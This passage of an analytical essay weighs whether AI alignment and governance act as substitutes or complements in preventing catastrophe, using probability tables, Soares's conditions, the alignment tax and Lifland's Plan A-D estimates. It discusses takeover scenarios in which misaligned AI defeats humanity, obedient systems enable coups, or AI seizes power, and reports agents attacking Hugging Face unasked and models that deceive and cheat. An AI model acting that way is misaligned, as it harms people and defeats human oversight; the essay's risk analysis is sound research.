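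Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to their four stories are structurally independent, but their own account gives reasons to doubt this. They argue that the money and talent going into AI make a technical plateau unlikely, and that a race makes it hard to agree on a ban. They expect companies to replace indifferent AI systems with ones they can exploit, and to give up some control over their systems in return for more power. Competition for the rewards of AI therefore threatens every layer. They also concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because a system in conflict with humanity is both misaligned and harder to control. An intelligent adversary would also look for gaps in the layers, so the gaps would not line up only by accident, as they do in the Swiss cheese model.

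Their formula can account for all this, because each probability in it is conditional on the earlier failures. In a note to the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. Her chances depend on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. If storms are the usual reason that boats don't come, the second company may be unlikely to send one either. The formula is still correct in that case, but it would be a mistake to use the second company's record in good weather. A moderate optimist who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance that all of them fail. If he takes each failure as evidence that the next layer is less likely to work, and uses 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% instead, he gets 16.8%.

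Narayanan and Kapoor defend the barriers against the argument about races. They observe that competition has often reduced safety, in industries such as steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation, and that regulation ended those races by making companies bear the cost of their accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a product. Their essay also leaves out military AI. That is a serious gap here, because a military race gives a government the most reason to weaken both safeguards at once, and no regulator stands above governments.

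Alignment and governance might also be less likely to fail together than independence implies, because an alignment failure can prompt regulators to act. If frightening accidents cut the chance of inadequate governance from 20% to 10% in the futures where alignment fails, both fail in 2% of futures instead of 4%. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, and mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships. But they note that cars kill more than a million people a year without provoking a ban, and that an accident big enough to shock everyone is less likely than a small one.

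This effect has a downside, because success at one barrier can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a city that a safety technology saves from an AI system in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Correlation between failures makes a low estimate of risk harder to defend, but it doesn't refute the rule that either alignment or governance is enough. In the example with three barriers, the race raises the probability that alignment and governance both fail from 4% to 7%. It also raises the risk of catastrophe when both fail, from 20% to about 46%, because the ordinary defences tend to fail in the same futures. The risk remains zero whenever at least one of the two is adequate. To refute the rule, a critic has to show that the risk is substantial when only alignment or only governance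 is adequate, for instance by describing a disaster that perfectly obedient AI systems could cause.

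## The case that both are needed

An AI system that obeys perfectly can still cause a disaster if the wrong person gives it orders, and even careful regulation can't make AI safe if nobody knows how to build a system that obeys. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously is likely to think that survival requires several things to all go right.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an argument of this kind in 2022. He described survival as a small target, correcting readers who thought he meant that ruin was one. He calls ruin disjunctive, meaning that it can happen in many ways, any one of which is enough, and he put its probability above 90% within our lifetimes.

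Soares thinks humanity will survive only if three groups of conditions hold. First, the state of the world must allow a good outcome, which requires a workable plan for using the first powerful AI systems, a leading developer that accepts the plan and has time to carry it out, and governments that don't prevent it through clumsy intervention. Second, researchers must solve technical alignment, which means foreseeing every lethal problem early enough to fix it and doing much of the work before they have an advanced system to study. Third, the developer's organisation must function well enough that its staff notice warning signs, can tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure, and don't leak the technology to less careful rivals. Only the second group is about alignment, while the other two are mostly about governance because they concern whether companies and states see the danger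 and act on it.

The three groups of conditions overlap because all of them involve time. A leading developer needs time to align its system before a rival deploys one, researchers need time if each result depends on the one before, and leaks matter partly because they shrink the developer's lead, say from three years to six months. Slowing the whole field down would therefore help with several conditions at once. Soares also concedes that a good enough technical solution might substitute for good teams or global coordination.

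His argument also needs a premise that the list leaves out, that an early misaligned system would defeat humanity. Defenders of this premise say that human intelligence is easy to beat. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, surpassed about 2,500 years of human thought about the game after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a program can easily practise it millions of times, which isn't true of killing eight billion people. Someone who rejects the premise can agree that all of Soares's conditions will fail and still give a low estimate.

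### How aligned systems could still lead to disaster

In the simplest route to failure, an alignment method exists but some developer doesn't use it, perhaps because it is expensive or would take months that a company in a race thinks it can't spare. Whether this counts as a failure despite adequate alignment depends on how advanced the developer is, because adequate alignment concerns only the most capable systems. If the careless company builds one of those, alignment is inadequate, however much researchers know. If the company is well behind, alignment is still adequate, and the question is how much harm a weaker misaligned system can do in a world of stronger aligned ones. This route therefore mostly shows that bad governance makes adequate alignment less likely, and is much less informative about the risk that remains once alignment is adequate.

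Aligned systems could also help a small group seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed many people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI systems that could replace soldiers, police and officials would remove this check. Good alignment would then help the plotters, because they could count on the systems to hand over any power the systems seized.

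An AI-enabled coup would carry a further danger if alignment had also failed. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with the means of taking over a country, and few people would be able to check those systems, which might keep the power for themselves. Bad governance would therefore do more damage if alignment were also bad, which is a reason to think of the two as substitutes.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, by Seth Herd, describes how obedient systems could lead to extinction. Herd expects the first aligned systems to follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and obedience is probably easier to engineer than good values. If nobody uses an early lead to stop further development, more and more people will control systems that can improve themselves. Any of them could order a system to hide, build its own factories, design new weapons and attack. Whoever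 attacks first probably wins, so each of them has a reason to attack early, and the most vicious have the least reason to hold back.

A commenter objected that if a first strike is so effective, a well-meaning owner could use the same capability early to prevent the spread. Herd accepted this but fears decent people would put off a bloody intervention until somebody worse acted. He notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far, with only nine participants, and thinks a handful of governments might keep a similar peace for a while. He mainly hopes that the first people to control such systems will declare and enforce a worldwide moratorium. That is a form of governance, and he thinks alignment is unlikely to be enough without it.

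Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process that could happen without anyone acting maliciously, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them, whereas one funded by oil revenue can be less responsive. If AI did most of the work, wages would dwindle and governments could rely on the profits of AI companies for revenue. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from their rivals.

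Some remedies could make this worse. If the state supported everyone who had lost their income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including limits on AI autonomy and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits of this sort to be stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. This weakens the case for complements a little, because that case requires governance to lower the risk substantially once it is in place, and it might not do so here.

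*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI development currently depends on chip factories, power grids and paying customers, so if disempowerment caused economic or political turmoil, AI progress might also stall.

### Which outcomes count as extinction or collapse

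Most of these futures would not count as catastrophes in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which counts only extinction or a near-total and lasting collapse. A permanent global dictatorship maintained with obedient AI would not qualify, and a war between the owners of rival AI systems would qualify only if it came close to killing everyone.

Whether gradual disempowerment meets the strict definition depends on how far it goes. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative if people stay prosperous but lose their influence, and absolute if they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could coincide with the biggest economic boom in history, so it clearly doesn't meet the definition. Absolute disempowerment could, because AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying things that only humans need. Kulveit and colleagues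 think this could plausibly end in extinction. Timing also matters, since a decline that left fifty million people alive in 2100 and none in 2200 would not affect a forecast that stops at 2100.

Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, does expect a fast and lethal version. In 2024 he gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He put most of that probability on a process that begins in the 2030s and kills the last humans between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's estimate, and he didn't make it conditional on adequate alignment, but it shows that someone can accept the strict definition and still think obedient AI would leave a very large risk.

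If a forecaster fills in the cells twice, with the same beliefs about the future but a different definition each time, she can end up treating alignment and governance as substitutes in one case and complements in the other.

| What counts as catastrophe (invented figures) | Both inadequate | Only governance adequate | Only alignment adequate | Both adequate | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
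| Extinction, collapse or permanent loss of control | 60% | 40% | 45% | 5% | −20 points |
| Extinction or collapse only | 40% | 25% | 5% | 1% | +11 points |

She thinks aligned systems without good governance would probably be used to dominate people but seldom to exterminate them. If domination counts, alignment is worth 15 points without governance and 35 with it, so the two are complements. If only extinction and collapse count, alignment is worth 35 points without governance and 24 with it, so they are substitutes.

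The concerned group gave a median of 20% on the strict question, so fear of a dictatorship can explain that figure only to the extent that members of the group expect the dictator to kill nearly everybody.

### Governance without alignment

Rules can't make a system safe if nobody knows how to make it safe. A regulator can demand tests, audits and insurance, but if every design would act against its owners once it became capable enough, the only useful option is to refuse them all. Refusal might work even if researchers never find out how to align these systems, since a system can't kill anyone if nobody builds it.

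Soares now recommends this himself. In his 2022 list, governments' main job was to stay out of the way. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current techniques. MIRI's *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with today's methods, but claims that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty with real monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents for checking compliance. They don't consider such a treaty unrealistic, provided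 world leaders come to believe in the danger.

Suppose someone this pessimistic puts the risk at 95% if both alignment and governance are inadequate, at 5% if only governance is adequate (the halt might break down), and at 3% if both are. She hasn't yet said what happens if only alignment is adequate. Call that risk *x*. Her interaction contrast is then

95 − 5 − *x* + 3 = 93 − *x*

If aligned systems are safe without governance, so that *x* is also 3%, the contrast is +90 points. If they are as deadly as misaligned ones, so that *x* is 95%, the contrast is −2 points. Even in that extreme case she barely treats the two as complements, because governance alone removes nearly all the risk and adding alignment reduces it only slightly further. A very high estimate of doom, and despair about alignment in particular, are therefore poor evidence that a forecaster thinks both are needed.

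This depends on what governments do, because governance can be adequate without a halt. Suppose the pessimist thinks that only half of the futures with adequate governance include a halt, and that milder rules achieve nothing. Her estimate of the risk with governance alone is then 50% (the average of 5% and 95%), and the contrast becomes 48 − *x*. If she also thinks that aligned systems in an unregulated race carry a 70% risk, the contrast is −22 points, and she does treat alignment and governance as complements. To find out which rule she follows, an interviewer would have to ask what she imagines governments doing.

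A halt also has to be possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping the computation used to train any AI system, enforcing the cap by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used, and prohibiting research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its authors believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the scheme less effective.

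An article in Persuasion explains that monitoring is feasible for now because one American company, NVIDIA, designs the great majority of the most advanced chips, and because the largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. But the article warns that within a few years, better algorithms and hardware could shrink the resources needed for superintelligence until inspectors can no longer find them. Governance alone might therefore be enough only until the end of this decade.

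A pause also might not last. A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a slightly worse than even chance of surviving until 2100. Many supporters of a pause would therefore use it to buy time for alignment research, so they still want alignment in the end. Someone who expects a halt to hold for a century can do without alignment.

Governance that reduces one danger may worsen another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution. People who fear misaligned or misused systems have reason to confine the most capable models to governments and trusted parties, while people who fear concentrated power have reason to spread access widely and make governments and AI companies disclose how they use the technology. A halt strict enough to prevent superintelligence would strongly favour control over distribution, and a government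 that enforced it while exempting its own laboratory would be well placed for a coup. People who worry about both dangers need governance to prevent both at once, so the two things they consider necessary may be two kinds of governance as much as governance and alignment.

According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the thesis depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In the two-by-two table, the difficulty of alignment affects how likely each cell is, while humanity's ability to resist affects the risk in the cells where alignment fails. Events before superintelligence could affect either, for instance if an early accident frightened governments into acting or gave defenders practice. A skeptic can disagree with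 the book on any of these questions and still agree with it about how alignment and governance combine.

### Lists that anyone can lengthen

One objection to this argument is that anyone making it can list as many things that must go right as they like. If they split "researchers solve alignment" into ten steps and give each an 80% chance, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. A skeptic can likewise split the path to catastrophe into many steps, as Joseph Carlsmith does with the premises of his argument about power-seeking AI, and get a small probability from individual estimates that look reasonable.

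Splitting a condition into more steps doesn't change the total probability, as long as each step's probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. If researchers have already foreseen the first nine lethal problems, they are probably good at foreseeing lethal problems, so an 80% chance that they foresee the tenth may be much too low.

Soares anticipates this objection and accepts part of it. He agrees that success on one condition is evidence of success on the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also says that adding more problems to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Suppose, for example, that humanity is competent and meets every condition in a quarter of futures, and meets each one only 20% of the time in the rest. Each condition then has a 40% chance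 of being met overall, but the chance of survival stays above 25% however many conditions are added.

| Number of conditions (invented figures) | Survival if conditions are independent | Survival if they share humanity's competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25% |

After the first few conditions on the list, the rest hardly change the forecast, because nearly all the remaining chance of success is in the competent worlds. A forecaster would do better to estimate how likely those worlds are than to think of an eleventh condition. Soares thinks they are unlikely, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, which at one stage included a ban on private testing. That is evidence about general competence, but from only one government in one emergency, and it can't support a figure as precise as 90%.

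Correlation between the conditions for survival weakens the pessimists' argument, because the conditions can all be met together. Correlation between the barriers to catastrophe also weakened the argument of optimists who counted several of them, because the barriers could all fail together in a race.

Even a list with no padding would leave open how alignment and governance combine. Reasons why alignment is hard make adequate alignment less likely, and reasons why governments are incompetent make adequate governance less likely, but neither kind of reason bears on the risk when one succeeds and the other fails. A forecaster could give alignment and governance independent 5% chances of success, think that either would be enough to save humanity, and think that everyone dies if both fail. Her estimate of doom would be 0.95 × 0.95, or slightly over 90%, which is as high as Soares's even though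 she doesn't think that both are needed.

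## The case for thresholds

Under the threshold rule, humanity avoids catastrophe if the combined effort of alignment and governance reaches the difficulty of the problem. If the problem is easy, either one is enough. If it is harder, survival takes both, and if it is hard enough, even both together will fail. Similarly, one person can push a stalled car along a flat road, but a slope may take two, and a steep enough hill will defeat both. Two people can therefore agree on the rule and still disagree about whether alignment and governance are substitutes, because they disagree about how difficult the problem is.

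### The alignment tax

*Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as what developers give up to make an AI system aligned, which might be money, computing power, performance or time. In a talk in April 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers can pay it, because someone persuades them to or because they coordinate with their rivals. Or researchers can reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align. Persuading and coordinating developers is largely governance work, while reducing the tax is technical work.

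Suppose a safe version of some system takes 12 months longer to build than an unsafe one, and the company building it is willing to wait 4 months. The gap is 8 months, so the company builds the safe version if

months that research saves + months that governance adds to the company's patience ≥ 8

A research advance that saves 5 months isn't enough on its own, and neither is a law that makes the company willing to wait 5 months longer, but together they are. If the safe version took only 8 months longer, the gap would be 4 months, and either the advance or the law would close it. If it took 20 months longer, even both together would not be enough.

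markovial and Dakara, in another introduction to the term, describe the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system costs all of its performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

The calculation is more complicated when several companies could each cause a catastrophe, because each must close its own gap. Published research lowers the tax for all of them, but a national law adds patience only where it applies. A law could add 5 months of patience in one country and none in another, where the least patient developer might be based.

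### Difficulty and competence

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) expands an informal scale by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, which runs from very easy to impossible. For every level except the last, Martin names a technique that would be enough to align AI systems powerful enough to transform the world. At level 1, systems simply do the commonsense version of what people ask. At level 2, developers also have to train them on human feedback across a wide range of situations. Level 4 requires methods for supervising work that unaided humans can't judge, and level 6 requires tools that detect deception inside the system. At level 8, systems become dangerous too suddenly for experiments to help, so researchers need a theory in advance. At level 10, no technique works. Martin placed the methods developers were using in 2023 between levels 2 and 3.

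The job of governance changes along this scale. If alignment is easy, Martin would move resources towards misuse and geopolitics. In the middle of the scale, governance should give the leading projects enough time to develop and apply harder techniques. At the hard end, tests of the most advanced systems should show how bad the situation is and build support for stopping.

Martin also gives a reason to think that effort below the threshold could be worse than none, whereas the simplest threshold models treat it as merely wasted. A technique that falls short can make a system look aligned while making it more useful and easier to sell. Developers then deploy the system more widely, and its remaining faults are harder to see.

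Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates two things that a single figure for risk mixes together. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which training methods produce systems that scheme against their developers. Nature sets these facts and people can only discover them. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that civilization would survive, and people can widen it. The overall chance of avoiding failure combines the two:

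chance of avoiding failure = the sum, over all problem profiles, of (probability of facing the profile × probability of avoiding failure on it)

A forecaster who learns that the problem is harder than she thought can therefore become more worried without losing any confidence in engineers or governments.

Carlsmith's own model of competence is similar in structure to the alignment tax. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it can build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Technical progress extends the range and restraint holds back the frontier, so both widen the margin between them. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak flashlight and a heat lamp that melts the slime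 safely, and they can stand still until the lamp has melted it.

The flashlight represents a third ability, risk evaluation, which belongs partly to alignment and partly to governance. Even a cautious developer won't hold back when it should if it overestimates its safety range. Adding technical progress and restraint together leaves out risk evaluation.

Whether restraint is enough by itself depends on the goal. Carlsmith defines "victory" as avoiding loss of control of AI while also gaining the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" as keeping control but giving up some of those benefits. Enough restraint, if it lasts, can achieve costly non-failure by itself, but victory also requires technical progress, with restraint until that progress is sufficient. Someone could therefore see alignment and governance as substitutes when the goal is survival and as complements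 when the goal is a good future. A question about catastrophe would reveal only the first belief.

### One rule, two opposite tables

A simple model shows how much depends on difficulty. Let adequate alignment and adequate governance each supply one unit of effort, and let the difficulty, *D*, be the number of units humanity needs to avoid catastrophe from any cause. *D* includes the effort needed to prevent misuse, since adequate alignment already means that the systems obey.

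If *D* is 0, humanity survives whatever it does. If *D* is 1, either alignment or governance is enough, and if *D* is 2, survival takes both. If *D* is 3 or more, catastrophe happens even with both. The risk in each cell is the probability that the effort falls short:

risk with both inadequate = P(*D* ≥ 1)

risk with only one adequate = P(*D* ≥ 2)

risk with both adequate = P(*D* ≥ 3)

The first success is worth P(*D* = 1), because it rescues exactly the futures that need one unit. The second is worth P(*D* = 2). The interaction contrast is the first minus the second, P(*D* = 1) − P(*D* = 2).

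Here are two imaginary forecasters who both accept this model.

| Invented figures | Expects an easy problem | Expects a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| P(*D* = 0) | 95% | 30% |
| P(*D* = 1) | 4% | 15% |
| P(*D* = 2) | 0.9% | 35% |
| P(*D* ≥ 3) | 0.1% | 20% |
| Risk with both inadequate | 5% | 70% |
| Risk with only one adequate | 1% | 55% |
| Risk with both adequate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Interaction contrast | +3.1 points | −20 points |

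The first forecaster treats alignment and governance as substitutes and the second treats them as complements, although both use the same rule to combine them. If a survey found this pattern among skeptics and concerned experts, the two groups might still share a theory of how alignment and governance interact and differ only in their beliefs about difficulty.

News could therefore also change a forecaster's answer. If experiments convinced the first forecaster that the problem was much harder than she had thought, she would start to regard alignment and governance as complements without having changed her mind about how they combine. If the second forecaster became even more pessimistic, his contrast would shrink toward zero. With probabilities of 5, 5, 10 and 80%, the risk is 95% with both inadequate and 80% with both adequate, and the contrast is only −5 points. A forecaster who is nearly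 certain of either doom or safety thinks that neither alignment nor governance makes much difference.

The two forecasters' signs are opposite only when changes in risk are measured in percentage points. In ratios, the first success divides the first forecaster's risk by 5 and the second divides it by 10, so alignment and governance are complements for her as well.

Carlsmith advises putting effort where it most improves the chance of avoiding failure, which may not be the worst case. For instance, preparing for a world in which anyone can turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence might lead to a coercive global regime with many other downsides. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and thinks that possibility deserves work too.

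Some published forecasts come close to the form this model needs. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland 2022), Eli Lifland, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and divided the rest among three kinds of success. He gave 10% to futures where alignment isn't very hard and common-sense precautions are enough, 20% to futures where hard technical work succeeds without much help from governance, and 20% to futures where it succeeds with very strong help from governance.

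Lifland was describing what he expected to happen, so these percentages may not be the probabilities that *D* is 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. Some of his 50%, for example, may be futures that better governance would have saved. If the percentages were those probabilities, the risk would be 90% with neither factor adequate, 70% with one and 50% with both, and the contrast would be zero. That also assumes governance alone could have replaced the technical work in his second group, which he didn't say. If it couldn't, the risk with only governance adequate would be 90% instead of 70%, and the contrast would be −20 points.

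### Why two levels can't show a threshold

The threshold model can fit any two-by-two table in which a success never raises the risk. If the two mixed cells are equal, the model reproduces the table exactly when P(*D* = 1) is the fall in risk from the first success, P(*D* = 2) is the fall from the second, and P(*D* ≥ 3) is the remaining risk. If the mixed cells differ, the model can still fit the table by letting one factor supply more effort than the other. Such a table therefore cannot be evidence for or against the threshold rule.

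Three levels of effort make the rule testable. Half effort on both alignment and governance adds up to the same total as full effort on either one and none on the other. If only the total matters, all of these combinations must carry the same risk.

Each cell in the next table gives two figures, the first from a forecaster who thinks efforts add up and the second from one who thinks half-measures achieve nothing.

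| Risk (invented): efforts add up / half-measures fail | No governance effort | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment effort | 80% / 80% | 60% / 80% | 40% / 40% |
| Half | 60% / 80% | 40% / 80% | 30% / 40% |
| Full | 40% / 40% | 30% / 40% | 20% / 20% |

If an interviewer asked only about no effort and full effort, both forecasters would answer 80, 40, 40 and 20%. They differ at the centre of the table, where the first says 40% and the second says 80%. They would also give different advice to a funder who can pay for one full effort or two half efforts. The first would be indifferent, while the second would say that splitting the money wastes all of it.

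This test needs a common unit. Without one, a defender of the threshold rule could reply that the second forecaster's half-measures supply no effort, so her figures fit the rule. The alignment tax can be measured in months, but Martin's scale only ranks its levels. He suspects that the steps from level 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are much bigger than the others, so three levels of progress at one point on the scale may not equal three levels at another.

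Even a sharp threshold can look gradual in a forecast. Someone who is certain that alignment either works or fails completely, but is unsure how much effort it takes, will give risks that fall steadily as effort rises, because each increase in effort raises the chance that the threshold has been passed. To find the threshold itself, an interviewer would have to specify the difficulty as well as the effort, for example by asking for the risk if alignment turns out to be at level 6. Under the threshold rule, the answers should then stay close to 100% until effort reaches some amount, and drop suddenly to near 0% after that.

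### Estimates by level of political will

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a slowdown and compares it with less cooperative policies. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, reports Lifland's estimates for five of these plans. Each estimate assumes the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. The risks below are 100% minus the probability Lifland gives of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The time is the period between the automation of coding and AI capable of taking over.

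| Plan | What happens | Time | Risk of misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | about 1 year | 75% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls buy more time | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
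| A | The United States and China agree a verified slowdown and open up their research | about 6 years | 28% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Five of the scenario's authors gave odds, and they consider Plan A unlikely, at 3 to 15%, and Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50%.

If the threshold rule is right and the plans lie along a single scale of effort, this series describes Lifland's beliefs about how difficult the problem is. In 25% of futures, it is easy enough for a race to end without a takeover. In another 15%, avoiding a takeover requires a company willing to use up its lead, in 5% domestic regulation, in 5% sabotage and in 22% an international slowdown. In the remaining 28%, even the slowdown isn't enough. A forecaster who was unsure where the threshold lay would give figures like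 these, with no single level of effort at which the danger disappears.

A single scale is a strong assumption, though. Going from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks but lowers the risk by 15 points, so Lifland must think that the resources a company puts into safety matter as well as the time. Sabotage gains more time than domestic regulation but also risks a war, which a column about misaligned takeover would not include.

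*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a newsletter post from July 2026, lists the objection that there may not be enough worlds in which Plan A turns a loss into a win. This objection follows directly from the threshold rule, under which extra effort is worth only the probability that it makes the difference between failure and success. By Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan B to Plan A would save 22% of futures. A critic who thinks the problem is either easy or hopeless would put that share close to zero, and could oppose the plan without doubting that governments can carry it out.

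Lifland's estimates each condition on only one factor, and the choice of outcome also limits what they could show. If alignment is adequate, the risk of a *misaligned* takeover is close to zero whatever governments do. The contrast then reduces to the risk when both alignment and governance are inadequate minus the risk when only governance is adequate, which can't be negative unless governance increases the risk. Forecasts that cover only misaligned takeover will therefore show either substitutes or no interaction.

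Lifland's estimates of a "great future" suggest that policy matters beyond preventing takeover. Under Plan A, he gives a 72% chance of avoiding takeover and a 42% chance of a great future, so about 58% of the futures without a takeover are great. Under Plan D, the chances are 25% and 10%, so 40% are. Futures that fall short of great include many in which nobody dies, so this doesn't establish that governance lowers the risk of extinction once systems are aligned.

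### Governance as bought time

Much of what Plan A offers is time for alignment research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more modest version of the same case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Two developments alarm him. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. And in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment.

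On this account, governance works mostly by giving alignment research more time to succeed. Progress is the speed of research multiplied by the time available, so each is worth more when there is more of the other, and a field that makes no useful progress gains nothing from a longer deadline. But whether they are substitutes still depends on the threshold, which is the amount of progress needed to solve the problem. Suppose researchers make one unit of progress a year and have three years, which gives three units. Doubling either the speed or the time gives six units, and doubling both gives twelve. Either doubling is enough if the problem takes five units, but researchers need both if it takes ten.

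Whether extra time helps also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" Studying alignment on 2023's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from their failures. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

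Lifland's older forecasts also suggest that time alone does little to reduce the risk. In 2022, he put the risk at 60% if AI with general human-level abilities arrived between 2025 and 2030, 50% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060, and 45% if it arrived later. Several decades of delay lowered his estimate by 15 points at most. In his 2026 figures, about five extra years under Plan A lower the risk by 47 points compared with a race. The comparison is loose because the two sets of estimates were made four years apart and measure different outcomes. But Plan A's extra years come when powerful systems exist to study, and governments have deliberately set those years aside for safety. A later arrival date guarantees neither, and Lifland noted in 2022 that longer timelines might even mean less time with strong systems.

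People could also spend the time and reach the wrong answer. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who predicts that humans working on alignment with AI systems would probably do this and push ahead instead of accepting that modern methods can't produce a safe superintelligence. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt development altogether, so for him bought time is useful mainly if it leads to more governance.

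A slowdown can also create a later problem. The same post mentions the worry that computing power would keep accumulating while AI research slowed, so that if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume at a higher speed. Partly for this reason, *AI 2040* proposes destroying computing capacity if the agreement breaks down. If that failed, the slowdown would make the following years more dangerous.

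Governance policies can delay AI progress by surprisingly little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of several proposals using his group's model of AI progress. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model to develop the next ones, the full automation of AI research would come only about two months later. A 14-day wait throughout the period would delay it by about two weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. A forecaster who hears that governance is "adequate" might picture any of these policies or the six years of Plan A.

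In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which he thinks probably requires an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, argues that Amodei has to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else would justify his company's strategy. Amodei's commercial position is a reason to check that belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Amodei and Lifland both want technical work and a slower pace, and both think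 the technical work needs the slower pace. They disagree mostly about how hard the problem will be.

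## Surveys that asked about every combination

Lifland's five plans don't specify the state of alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that asked about several factors in combination, but neither used alignment and governance as its factors. The studies are therefore better evidence of how such a survey works, and what can go wrong with it, than of which rule forecasters follow.

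### Sixteen scenarios

The earlier study followed up the interviews in which McCaslin and colleagues had collected possible warning signs of extinction from AI. Between February and May 2024, skeptical superforecasters answered questions about every combination of four events that they had previously rated as especially informative.

| Event | Deadline | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| AI excludes people from public life | 2030 | For example, AI systems keep at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year |
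| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible | 2030 | At least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists think someone could create one within 70 years, and at least 30% think it would probably cost under $5 million |
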